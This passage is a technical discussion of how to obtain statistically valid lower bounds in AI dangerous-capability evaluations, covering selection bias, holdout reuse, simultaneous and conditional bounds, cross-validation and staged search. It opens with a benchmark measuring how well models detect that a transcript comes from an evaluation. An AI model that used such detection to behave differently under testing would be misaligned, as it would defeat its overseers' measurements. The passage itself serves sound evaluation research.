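*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) measures how well a model can tell whether a transcript comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use. The model reads the transcript and answers several probe questions, such as whether the conversation was part of a benchmark. An earlier benchmark picked five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. *EvalDetectBench* instead treats the choice of questions as elicitation and selects them separately for each model.

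They set aside 20% of the transcripts, about 130, for calibration. This slice has a balanced mix of evaluations and ordinary use, and of chats and longer tasks with tools. They then try every set of up to five questions from a list of 20, 21,699 sets in all, and keep the one with the highest AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

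With so many candidates and so few transcripts, the best calibration score is likely to be too high, so the researchers compared calibration with held-out performance for four models, using 250 transcripts. The chosen questions reached a held-out AUROC of 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-5.1. With about four or more questions, they did at least as well as the earlier fixed set, except on GPT-5.4, where the two were close. They also beat the average of 500 random sets of the same size. The held-out results show that choosing questions for each model improved performance, which calibration scores alone could not have shown.

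For their main results, Li and colleagues report AUROC on the full suite of 746 transcripts, using questions chosen on the calibration slice. If the full suite includes that slice, about a fifth of the transcripts were used both to choose the questions and to compute the AUROC. The effect is probably small, but an evaluator who wants a lower bound should leave the slice out.

### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

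Once the evaluator has seen a held-out score, it may influence their next specification. Suppose the evaluator is disappointed by a score of 18 out of 60, changes the prompt and tries again, then reports the best of five such attempts. This reintroduces selection bias. If the errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five "95%" lower bounds is too high.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that people usually use a held-out set more than once, to tune settings, decide when to stop, and choose what to try next. The paper limits the resulting risk of error by counting how much the analyst could have learned. If everything learned so far fits into b yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^b specifications the analyst could try next. If the bound for any one of them fails with probability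 β, the chance that it fails for the one the analyst chooses is at most 2^b × β.

In the invented case, suppose the evaluator has used the 60 held-out tasks five times and now wants a 95% bound for a sixth specification. The Hoeffding margin depends on what the evaluator learned from the first five:

| Feedback from the first five uses | Possible sixth specifications | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|
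| None | 1 | 0.16 |
| Whether each score passed a set mark | 32 | 0.23 |
| Each score out of 60 | 61⁵, about 845 million | 0.44 |

After five exact scores, a result of 0.30 would give no useful bound. This is a worst case, because nobody has a different plan for each of 845 million histories. But an evaluator who can't say what they would have done under other results can't justify using a smaller number.

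#### Reusable holdouts and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst access to the held-out data only through a program. The analyst submits a specification, and the program compares its development score with its held-out score. If the two are close, the program only confirms this. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The number of submissions it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the number that overfit the development data stays below a limit that grows with the square of that size. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives explicit error bounds for Thresholdout.

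*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a similar safeguard for machine-learning competitions. The program publishes a new score, rounded, only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so competitors can't learn from small random differences. For k submissions and n test items, the largest error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n, whereas with an ordinary public leaderboard it can grow with the square root of k.

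These guarantees need far more data than most dangerous-capability evaluations have. With 20 submissions and 60 tasks, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees, at 95% confidence, only that the published best score is within about 0.8 of the truth, even at the most favourable margin. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take about 28,000 tasks. The requirement also rises when several teams share the test. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor holds.

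Detailed feedback weakens the protection further. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that show scores on several criteria, such as coding and mathematics. More submissions can then count as the best at something, and each one reveals information. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems that sent each question to one of two models at random, then combining them by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker finished first on the test questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard also showed the task scores of every system that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

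Ordinary reuse seems to do much less harm than deliberate attacks. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than a hundred competitions that found little severe overfitting, and they leave open how often normal development causes the problem they describe. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers built new test sets for old benchmarks. Scores were noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over, which suggests that overfitting was not the main cause of the drop. These results are more reassuring for comparing systems than for setting a lower bound, which depends on the score itself.

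#### Planning for more than one use

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting argument to systems that repeatedly improve themselves. In each round, a program proposes K changes, and the evaluator returns only which one, if any, it accepted. After t − 1 rounds with p acceptances, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories. The paper's method, REUSE, divides the permitted error among these possible histories, so each later comparison needs stronger evidence.

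In a test of REUSE on classifying types of forest cover, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the evaluator checked them on a fixed set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. With other methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements when checked on 50,000 further examples. With REUSE, no such changes were accepted, and the final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

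On 60 tasks, REUSE would rarely accept a candidate. If two specifications give different results on 30% of tasks, then by the formula in Sun and colleagues, even the first comparison, with a single candidate, could reliably detect only improvements of about 23 points or more. REUSE also certifies how much a system has improved since the start, so the evaluator would still need a separate bound on the system's success rate.

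A small evaluation can use a simpler version of the same idea. The evaluator plans at most five tests on the held-out set, allows each an error rate of 1%, and has a colleague report only whether the bound reached a target. The evaluator stops at the first "yes", so every answer before a given test was "no". Because only one history is possible before each test, the total error rate is at most 5%, the sum of the five rates. With 18 passes out of 60, the exact bound is 0.17 at the 1% level, compared with 0.20 at the 5% level. If the evaluator sees the scores or reads the failures between tests, this guarantee no longer holds.

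### Using every task to choose and to report

If the evaluator holds out 60 of the 100 tasks, only 40 are left for choosing a specification, and the chosen specification's score on those 40 doesn't count towards the bound. The evaluator can instead run all 20 specifications on all 100 tasks and correct the bound for having selected the highest-scoring one.

#### A simultaneous bound on all candidates

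If the evaluator computes a bound for every candidate and all of the bounds hold, then the winner's bound holds too. With K candidates, it is enough to allow each bound an error rate of α/K, because the chance that at least one fails is then no more than K × α/K = α. This is called a Bonferroni correction, and it works however strongly the scores are correlated. In Hoeffding's formula, the margin becomes:

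√(ln(K/α) / (2n))

For 20 candidates, 100 tasks and α = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(400) / 200), or about 0.17. Suppose all 20 candidates have a true rate of 0.30 and the best one scores 0.39, which is about what chance would produce if their errors were independent. The ordinary exact lower bound for 39 passes out of 100 is 0.31, which is above the true rate. The simultaneous Hoeffding bound is 0.22, and the exact binomial formula with an error rate of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 gives 0.26.

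The guarantee covers all 20 specifications at once, so the evaluator may report any of them for any reason, such as reporting the second-best because it is cheaper to run. The highest of the 20 bounds is also a lower bound on the best true rate among them. If the actor could use all 20, it is therefore a lower bound on reachable capability too. The margin grows slowly with K and would be 0.20 with 200 candidates.

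The evaluator must fix all K candidates before seeing any results on these tasks. Blum and Hardt's derivation assumes this, and it no longer holds if the evaluator reads the failed attempts and writes another prompt. K must also count every candidate that could have won, even those the evaluator abandoned early. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) allows any search method to produce the list of candidates, provided that the statistical guarantee covers the whole list.

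The evaluator could combine the two approaches by searching freely on the 40 development tasks, freezing the best three specifications, and running all three on the 60 held-out tasks with an error rate of 0.05/3 each. If the best of the three passed 18 tasks, its exact lower bound would be 0.18. This is 0.02 lower than if the evaluator had tested that specification alone, but testing three gives some protection against having picked one that was merely lucky on the development tasks.

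Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, show how much such a correction can widen a 95% interval. They measured how much better than the best single model one could do by always picking, from eight language models, one that answered the question correctly. On 200 maths problems, the gain was 20.0 percentage points. The ordinary interval, which did not account for choosing the best model on the same data, ran from 14.7 to 26.2. The corrected interval ran from 4.1 to 35.6. Part of the extra width comes from combining separate intervals for the two quantities being compared, a method they describe as deliberately conservative.

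#### Inference conditional on which candidate won

A simultaneous bound is correct in at least 95% of repeated uses, but it may be wrong much more often among the uses where one particular candidate wins. Suppose 19 specifications have true rates of 0.30 and one has a true rate of 0.10. The weak one would almost never win. If it did, it would probably have passed more than 30 of the 100 tasks. Its simultaneous Hoeffding bound would then be at least 0.13, which is above its true rate. Such cases are so rare that they hardly affect the overall error rate.

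Conditional inference requires the bound to be right at least 95% of the time for each possible winner, counting only the times that candidate wins. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical trials to illustrate when this guarantee is needed. Someone who picked drug A because it won and wants to know how well drug A works needs a conditional guarantee, but someone who only wants to know how well the winning treatment works, whichever it is, may not. By the same reasoning, a simultaneous bound is enough for the claim that the actor can reach at least L, because reachable capability is the same whichever specification wins. A claim about one named scaffold needs the conditional guarantee.

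The standard conditional method, called polyhedral, compares the winner's score only with scores that would also have beaten the runner-up's. Suppose the winner scores 0.39, and treat the scores as independent and roughly normal. If the runner-up scored 0.30, the conditional lower bound is about 0.29, slightly below the uncorrected 0.31. If the runner-up scored 0.38, the conditional bound falls below zero, because a specification that barely won could have done so with almost any true rate.

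When many candidates are similar, the top scores are often close, which can make polyhedral intervals extremely wide. In an example with normally distributed data, Bakshi and colleagues found that these intervals were almost six times as long as those from their own method, which adds some randomness to the choice. Because a higher score only makes a candidate more likely to win, a narrow win is weaker evidence of luck. The user sets how much selection quality to give up, and the method computes how much randomness to add.

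In the same example, splitting the data in half gave intervals only a little longer than the randomised method's but chose noticeably worse candidates. The randomised method's guarantee is exact for normal data with known variances and only approximate for pass-or-fail scores on 100 tasks. The exact binomial bound on held-out tasks meets the same conditional standard without approximation, because its error rate is at most 5% whichever specification is selected on the development tasks.

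## Cross-validation when there are few tasks

An evaluator with only 30 tasks can hardly spare any to hold out. Machine-learning researchers usually handle small data sets with cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn so that every item counts towards the score.

In k-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the tasks at random into k equal groups, called folds. With 100 tasks and k = 5, each fold has 20 tasks. The evaluator trains a model on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing once. The average of the five test scores is the cross-validated score. To choose among candidates, the evaluator computes this score for each one and picks the candidate with the highest.

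### Fixed specifications gain nothing from folds

Rotating the folds is useful when a candidate specification is fitted to the tasks. If the specification includes fine-tuning on development tasks, its score on those tasks would be too high, and cross-validation avoids this. But a fixed prompt, scaffold or token budget isn't fitted to the other four folds, so the evaluator runs the same specification on every fold.

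Suppose such a specification passes 6, 6, 10, 7 and 10 tasks in the five folds. The fold scores are 0.30, 0.30, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.50, and their average is 0.39. The ordinary score is also 0.39, because the specification passed 39 of the 100 tasks. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2026) uses a fixed rule as its baseline. If the rule has error rate p, the mean squared error of its cross-validated estimate on n examples is p(1 − p)/n, whatever the number of folds.

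Choosing the best of 20 cross-validated scores is therefore the same as choosing the best of 20 ordinary scores, with the same selection bias.

The winner's score is also too high when the candidates do learn from the data. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated data sets of 40 samples, with 6,000 random numbers per sample in place of gene measurements. They split the samples evenly into two classes with no real difference between them, then tuned two kinds of classifier to minimise the cross-validated error. The tuned classifier's cross-validated error was below 30% in 38% of the data sets for one kind and in 18.5% for the other, although both did no better on new samples than the 50% error rate expected by chance.

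### Nested cross-validation

Varma and Simon's remedy is to treat the choice itself as part of the training and repeat it inside each rotation:

1. Divide the tasks at random into five folds.
2. Set fold 1 aside and carry out the whole selection procedure on the other 80 tasks.
3. Score the chosen specification on fold 1.
4. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside.
5. Average the five scores.

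If the candidates need training, the selection in step 2 has its own cross-validation, and the method is named after this inner loop. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), the number of training runs in the search is the number of outer folds times inner folds times configurations. With five outer folds, four inner folds and 20 ways of fine-tuning, that is 400 training runs. Fixed specifications need no extra runs, because the evaluator only has to add up the results of the original 2,000 runs in a different way.

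In the invented case, where all 20 true rates are 0.30, the result might look like this:

| Fold set aside | Specification chosen | Passes on the other 80 tasks | Passes on the 20 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No. 7 | 33 | 6 |
| 2 | No. 7 | 33 | 6 |
| 3 | No. 12 | 33 | 5 |
| 4 | No. 7 | 32 | 7 |
| 5 | No. 3 | 32 | 5 |

The chosen specifications passed about 41% of the tasks used to choose them, but only 29 of the 100 tasks set aside. The nested score is therefore 0.29, close to the true rate of 0.30. In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation also gave error estimates very close to those on independent data, whether or not the classes really differed.

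*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that the outer loop evaluates the procedure that chooses the specification. Three different specifications won, so the 0.29 is not the score of any one of them. An evaluator who has to name one would probably name No. 7, which passed the most tasks overall, but its true rate could be lower than the average that the nested score estimates.

Nested cross-validation also requires a selection procedure that the evaluator can repeat from scratch. A program can search for a prompt on 80 tasks, discard everything it found, and start again on a different 80. A person who has read the failures in fold 2 will still remember them when that fold is held out.

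When the candidates are fixed, the evaluator can use many random divisions instead of five folds. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) describes one way to do this. The evaluator draws 100 tasks with replacement from the original 100, picks the specification that does best on them, and scores it on the tasks left out of the draw, usually about 37. The average score over a few hundred draws estimates how well the selection procedure does, and computing it requires no further training or runs. Like the nested score, this average is an estimate and not a lower bound.

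#### Why the target is still a lower bound on reachable capability

Let ŝ₁ to ŝ₅ be the specifications chosen in the five rotations. The nested score estimates the average of their true rates. An average can't exceed its largest member, so if the actor could use all five specifications:

(p(ŝ₁) + … + p(ŝ₅)) / 5 ≤ the highest of the five ≤ R

Any valid lower bound on the average is therefore a valid lower bound on reachable capability.

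This removes a difficulty that occupies much of the statistical literature. A hospital that trains a model to detect cancer wants to know the error rate of the model it will use, which it trains on all the data. Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, points out that k-fold cross-validation instead estimates the average error rate of the k models trained on parts of the data. Huang found cases in which this difference, which researchers commonly assume is negligible, made cross-validation a less accurate estimate than the error on the training data, at least for the error rates of individual classes. An evaluator needs the two quantities to be close when making a claim about specification No. 7, but not when claiming only that the actor can reach a certain success rate.

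### Why a valid interval is hard to get

The 100 results, 29 of them passes, are not independent, because the specification run on each of the two folds was chosen partly using the tasks in the other fold. An ordinary bound assumes independence, so it does not apply to the pooled results.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, show that the variance of a cross-validated score has three components. For n tasks in k folds, it is:

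a₁/n + a₂ × (n/k − 1)/n + a₃ × (n − n/k)/n

Here a₁ is the variance of the result on a single task, a₂ is the covariance between two tasks in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance between two tasks in different folds. With 100 tasks and five folds, the formula becomes 0.01a₁ + 0.19a₂ + 0.80a₃. The ordinary calculation assumes that a₂ and a₃ are zero.

Even a small covariance matters because so many pairs of tasks share it. Suppose a₁ is 0.21, a₂ is zero and a₃ is 0.001, so the correlation between tasks in different folds is about 0.005. Compared with a₃ = 0, the variance rises from 0.0021 to 0.0029, and the standard error from 0.046 to 0.054. A correlation this small is far too small to detect in 100 results.

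Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data, and noted that estimators that ignore the correlations can grossly underestimate it. Their theorem does not rule out estimators that are deliberately too large or that work under extra assumptions.

A choice between two fixed options is enough to create the dependence. Nachum and colleagues study a rule that always predicts whichever of two labels was more common in the training data. When the labels are random, this is like choosing between two specifications that each have a true rate of 0.50 and never pass the same task. Suppose an evaluator runs 100-fold cross-validation on 100 tasks, holding out one task at a time. Unless the two specifications pass exactly 50 tasks each, removing one task never changes the winner, so the nested score equals the winner's ordinary score, which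 is at least 0.51. If they tie, removing any task makes the specification that fails it the winner, so the nested score is zero. Ties occur about 8% of the time, and the zeros bring the average down to exactly 0.50, so the nested score is unbiased even though it equals the winner's inflated score the other 92% of the time.

For this rule, Nachum and colleagues show that the mean squared error grows in proportion to √k/n, so fewer folds are better. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) found in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* that more folds are better for a rule that learns a linear function, so no number of folds is best for every selection procedure.

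#### Bounds that avoid the variance

The evaluator can bound each fold separately, because the tasks in a fold played no part in choosing the specification that ran on it. Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, compute a bound for each fold and average the results. For all five bounds to hold together at 95% confidence, each may have an error rate of 1%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for 20 tasks is then:

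√(ln(100) / 40) ≈ 0.34

That is larger than the nested score of 0.29. Exact binomial bounds do better and average about 0.09 for the five folds in the table.

Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999) prove in *Beating the Hold-Out* that the evaluator doesn't need five separate bounds. The average over k folds satisfies Hoeffding's inequality as if the evaluator had tested on n/k tasks, so the margin is √(ln(20) / 40), or 0.27, which leaves a bound of 0.02. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the average is strictly more accurate than the score on a single fold when there are more than two folds and fewer than n. But the proof doesn't quantify the improvement, so the evaluator can't use it to claim a smaller margin. The single split gave a bound of 0.20, well above any of these.

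#### Approximate intervals

Statisticians have looked for narrower intervals that work in practice. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, began by testing the ordinary interval on a simulated classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 features. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended 10%.

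Their alternative repeats the whole cross-validation on many subsets of the data to estimate how much its result tends to differ from the true value. Bates and colleagues call this nested cross-validation too, but its purpose is to estimate uncertainty, not to separate selection from scoring. The method gave roughly correct coverage in many examples where the ordinary interval failed. It takes a lot of computing when the models need training, because each of the many cross-validations involves many model fits (*Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, 2026).

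Other methods rely on stability, which means that replacing one data point hardly changes the result. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) show in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that this condition can fail when two similar models are compared. Cross-validation gave accurate intervals for the error of a single model fitted with the Lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors. But the intervals for the difference in error between two Lasso models with slightly different settings missed the true value far too often. They prove that the comparison stays unstable however large the sample, because the effect of replacing a data point is large relative to the tiny difference between the models. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model in two similar ways and compares the results by cross-validation could have the same problem.

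These intervals may be good enough to describe a nested score's uncertainty. They are a weak basis for a safety claim with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%, because their coverage depends on large samples, stability, or the new problem resembling the simulated ones.

### Progressive validation

Blum and colleagues also propose a method that avoids circular dependence between folds by using the tasks in one direction only:

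1. Put the 100 tasks in random order.
2. Choose a specification using the first 20.
3. Run the chosen specification on task 21 and record whether it passes.
4. Choose again using the first 21 tasks, and run the new choice on task 22.
5. Continue to task 100. The score is the share of the 80 scored tasks that passed.

The evaluator makes every choice before seeing the task that tests it. If Xₜ is 1 for a pass on task t and 0 for a failure, and ŝₜ is the specification chosen for that task, then Xₜ − p(ŝₜ) has an expected value of zero, whatever happened on earlier tasks. The 80 results are still not independent, since earlier ones influence later choices. But no way of choosing can make the errors lean upwards, just as a gambler can't gain an edge by switching between fair games. Blum and colleagues prove that Hoeffding's inequality therefore holds as it would for 80 ordinary held-out tasks:

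√(ln(20) / 160) ≈ 0.137

If 24 of the 80 tasks pass, the score is 0.30 and the 95% lower bound is 0.163. This bound applies to the average true pass rate of the 80 chosen specifications, many of which will be the same. As with nested cross-validation, this average can't exceed R if the actor could use any of them.

The evaluator can get a higher bound by bounding R directly. No choice has a true rate above R, so the probability of 24 or more passes is no higher than it would be for a single specification with a true rate of R on every task. The exact binomial formula is therefore valid for R and gives about 0.22, but it isn't valid for the average true rate of the 80 choices. For that average, Kääriäinen and Langford use the worst possible sequence of success rates to get a bound somewhat weaker than the binomial one.

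The 0.22 is only slightly above the 0.20 from the single split, and below the 0.26 from the simultaneous bound for 20 candidates fixed in advance. Progressive validation is more useful when the evaluator keeps inventing specifications and can't say how many there might have been.

It also suits people better than nested cross-validation does, because the evaluator never has to forget tasks they have already seen. They can read the failures on the first 20 tasks, rewrite the prompt, freeze it, run it on the next ten, and read those failures too. Kääriäinen and Langford updated their choice only ten times in their experiments to save computation. Updating in batches doesn't weaken the Hoeffding bound, since each choice still comes before the tasks that test it.

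The drawback is that early choices are based on few tasks. Suppose one specification has a true rate of 0.50 and the other 19 have 0.30. On the first 20 tasks, the best specification passes 10 on average, but the highest scorer among the other 19 also passes nearly 10. After 80 tasks, the best specification has passed 40 on average and the highest scorer among the others about 32, so the evaluator nearly always chooses the best one. The early mistakes bring the average true rate of the chosen specifications below 0.50, so the bound is valid but lower than it could be. Starting with 40 tasks would improve the early choices, but only 60 would remain for scoring and the margin would rise to 0.16.

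The guarantee fails if the evaluator uses information about later tasks to make earlier choices. This happens if the evaluator has already read all 100 transcripts, or wrote the candidate prompts after seeing which tasks the model tends to fail. The guarantee also fails if the evaluator stops as soon as the score looks high, or reshuffles the tasks after a disappointing result and reports the better result. The evaluator has to fix the task order, the starting point and the number of scored tasks beforehand.

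### Related tasks in different folds

Related tasks must stay together in cross-validation, as they must in a single split. Suppose the 100 hacking tasks include five from each of 20 vulnerable programs, and an automated search adds notes about particular programs to the prompt. With those notes, the model passes 60% of tasks on programs used in the search, but only 30% on new ones.

If the evaluator assigns tasks to five folds at random, about 99.9% of tasks will share a program with at least one of the 80 tasks outside their fold. The nested score will therefore be about 0.60, twice the success rate against a new target. *Model validation in machine learning* warns that nested cross-validation cannot fix an outer split that leaks in this way. Adding more tasks on the same 20 programs wouldn't help either. The evaluator has to assign whole programs to folds, four to each.

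A leak confined to the inner loop does less damage. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how language models represent whether an answer is correct, kept related items together in the outer folds but not in the inner ones. If related items end up on both sides of an inner split, the researchers may choose a worse setting, but the outer score still measures how well that setting works on unfamiliar items.

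Information can also leak before the evaluator makes any folds. Varma and Simon describe studies in which researchers used all the data to pick the most informative genes and then cross-validated only the later steps. This can give error estimates close to zero on data with no real difference between the classes. An evaluator makes the same mistake if they read failures on all 100 tasks, write 20 prompts in response, and then use nested cross-validation to choose among them, because every prompt already reflects the tasks in every fold.

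Progressive validation also needs to keep tasks from the same program together. The evaluator puts the 20 programs in random order, uses four to start, and averages the five results on each of the other 16. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to 16 scores instead of 80, and the margin is √(ln(20) / 32), or about 0.31. A score of 0.30 would give a lower bound of zero, so this evaluator would learn more by adding tasks from new programs than by rearranging the existing ones.

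## How many specifications to try on a fixed budget

Trying more specifications improves the chance that one is good, but it also widens the margin or uses up tasks and runs. The evaluator wants the highest valid lower bound, which is the selected specification's score minus its margin, so a higher score helps only if it rises by more than the margin does.

### What more candidates cost

Suppose the candidates in the invented case differ in quality, with true success rates that average 0.30 and have a standard deviation of 0.05. With independent errors and Hoeffding margins at 95% confidence, four designs would give these results on average:

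| Design | Runs | Expected score | Margin | Expected bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 candidates on 100 tasks | 2,000 | 0.427 | 0.173 | 0.254 |
| 200 candidates on 100 tasks | 20,000 | 0.486 | 0.204 | 0.282 |
| 100 candidates on 20 tasks | 2,000 | 0.586 | 0.436 | 0.150 |
| 20 candidates on 40 tasks, then the winner on the other 60 | 860 | 0.353 | 0.158 | 0.195 |

The first three designs use a simultaneous bound on all candidates, and the fourth uses a held-out bound.

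Increasing the number of candidate specifications from 20 to 200 widens the margin by only 0.031. The wider search is therefore worthwhile if it raises the best score by more than about three points, and here it raises it by six.

This comparison leaves out the cost. At $10 a run, the 18,000 extra runs cost $180,000 and raise the bound by less than three points. The comparison also assumes that the 180 new candidates are as good as the first 20, although people usually try their best ideas first. A rise of more than three points wouldn't prove that the search found anything better, either. If all 200 candidates had a true rate of 0.30, luck alone would raise the expected best score from 0.386 to 0.426, though the bound would still be valid.

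With only 2,000 runs, testing 100 candidates cuts the number of tasks for each from 100 to 20. This widens the margin by 0.263, so the best score would have to rise by more than 26 points to compensate. The number of tasks matters far more than the number of candidates. With 200 candidates, 139 tasks each would be enough to keep the margin at 0.173. But this comparison assumes that every candidate gets the same number of tasks, and an evaluator can do much better by dropping weak candidates early.

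**From a simultaneous bound to a split.** The evaluator can work out when a split has the smaller margin. If a share h of the n tasks is held out, the two margins are equal when:

ln(K/α) / n = ln(1/α) / (hn)

The number of tasks cancels, which leaves:

K = (1/α)^((1 − h)/h)

For a 40/60 split and α = 0.05, the break-even number of candidates, K, is 20^(2/3), or about 7.4, so the split has the smaller margin when there are eight or more candidates. If the evaluator holds out half the tasks, K is 20, and if they hold out 80%, it is about two.

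With 20 candidates, the split has a smaller margin than the simultaneous method (0.158 against 0.173), but its expected bound is six points lower. The simultaneous method chooses better because it uses all 100 tasks, and the winner's lucky score offsets part of the wider margin. The difference falls to under three points if the same tasks are hard under every specification, because luck then affects the selection less. If one candidate had a true rate of 0.60 and the rest 0.30, luck would add little to the winner's score. The split would then give a slightly higher bound, about 0.44 against 0.43, provided it picked the right candidate.

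The margin comparison also omits two advantages of splitting, which needs 860 runs instead of 2,000 and lets the evaluator keep inventing specifications during development. The evaluator could use the remaining 1,140 runs to increase the number of candidates tried on the 40 development tasks to 48, but the expected bound would rise only from 0.195 to about 0.205, because 40 tasks are too few to identify the best candidate.

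The quality of the candidates may matter more than the number of rounds spent refining them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong AI models write scaffolds for a weaker model. Each strong model could test its drafts on 195 questions about what people in a story believe or want, and the researchers scored the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions. The weaker model's accuracy rose from 0.49 without a scaffold to an average of 0.76 with one, ranging from 0.56 to 0.88 depending on which model wrote the scaffold. The number of times a model tested its drafts was almost unrelated to the final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.17. But the models tested only 2 to 15 times, and the rules encouraged them to test sparingly, so this is weak evidence about searches over hundreds of candidates.

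### The chance of choosing the wrong specification

Suppose an evaluator compares two specifications on 40 development tasks, and their true rates are 0.40 and 0.30. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two scores averages 0.10, with a standard error of:

√((0.24 + 0.21) / 40) ≈ 0.106

The better specification ranks first about 83% of the time if ties are broken at random. Against 19 others with true rates of 0.30, it ranks first only about a third of the time, because one of the others often scores higher by chance. The selected specification then has an average true rate of 0.33.

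With 100 development tasks, the better specification would beat one rival about 93% of the time and all 19 rivals about 60% of the time. With the run variance of 0.09 assumed earlier, running every candidate on the same 40 tasks would give about the same chances if the same tasks are hard under every specification, because only run variance would then affect the ranking.

Choosing the wrong specification leaves the bound valid but lowers it by the gap between the chosen specification and the best one tested. Small gaps are the hardest to detect, but missing them lowers the bound the least. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* reports simulations from 2023 in which one option had an average reward of 0.50 and 19 others had 0.45. A method that repeatedly drops the worse half of the options still chose wrongly 18% of the time after 16,000 trials, or 800 per option. Successive rejects,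 a method that drops one option at a time, chose wrongly 4% of the time. An evaluator with 100 tasks has no realistic way to detect a five-point advantage reliably, but missing it would lower the bound by only five points.

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, show how large a difference between two agents must be before a standard test detects it. The test compares the agents on the same tasks and uses only the m tasks that one passes and the other fails. If the same agent passes all m, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m, which falls below 0.05 only when m is at least six. On 40 tasks, six is a difference of 15 percentage points, and the difference must be larger if the other agent passes any of the m tasks. For their 48 software tasks, they estimate that the true difference would have to be 20.7 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

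An evaluator should choose the higher-scoring specification even when the difference isn't significant, because a lower bound doesn't require proof that the chosen specification is the best.

### Searching in stages

Testing every candidate specification on the same number of tasks wastes runs on clearly weak ones. In a staged search, the evaluator screens many candidates on a few tasks, drops the weakest, and spends the remaining runs on the finalists. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang et al., 2024) describes a standard version called sequential halving, which splits the budget equally between rounds. In each round, the evaluator tests all surviving candidates on the same number of tasks, then drops the lower-scoring half.

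With 20 candidates and 40 development tasks, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Run all 20 on the first 10 tasks (200 runs).
2. Run the best 10 on the next 10 tasks (100 runs).
3. Run the best 5 on the last 20 tasks (100 runs).
4. Choose the finalist with the highest score over all 40 tasks, and run it on the 60 held-out tasks.

The search takes 400 runs instead of 800, so the evaluator could screen 40 candidates with the original 800 runs. The risk of eliminating the best candidate is greatest in the first round. If one candidate has a true success rate of 0.40 and the others have 0.30, the better one has roughly a 27% chance of being eliminated after 10 tasks. Most of these eliminations don't change which candidate is selected, because a candidate that does badly on the first 10 tasks would usually not have come first on all 40 either.

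#### Staging with a simultaneous bound

A budget of 2,000 runs covers 20 candidates on 100 tasks each or 100 candidates on 20 tasks each. With staged search, the evaluator can instead run 100 candidates on 10 tasks, the best 40 on another 10, and the best 7 on the remaining 80, which takes 1,960 runs. Because the finalists have results on all 100 tasks, their simultaneous margin is 0.195, compared with 0.436 when all 100 candidates are run on 20 tasks each.

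This bound is valid because the correction covers the score each of the 100 candidates would have had on all 100 tasks, whether or not the evaluator ran it. K is therefore still 100, and the evaluator must write all 100 specifications in advance.

The guarantee of a valid lower bound comes from the correction or from held-out tasks, not from the search. Farzaneh and Simeone describe successive halving and similar methods as best-effort procedures, which save computation and improve average performance but do not account for the uncertainty in the winning score.

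#### Which tasks to use for screening

Candidates should face the same tasks in each round, so that none gains from an easier set. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, tested this by replaying searches in which they already knew every scaffold's score on 300 tasks. For pairs of scaffolds whose 300-task scores differed by at most three points, they measured how often 60 tasks ranked the pair correctly. With a separate random set for each scaffold, the ranking was right 63% of the time. A shared random set raised this to 65%, and a shared set of tasks on which earlier scaffolds had given varied results raised it to 73%.

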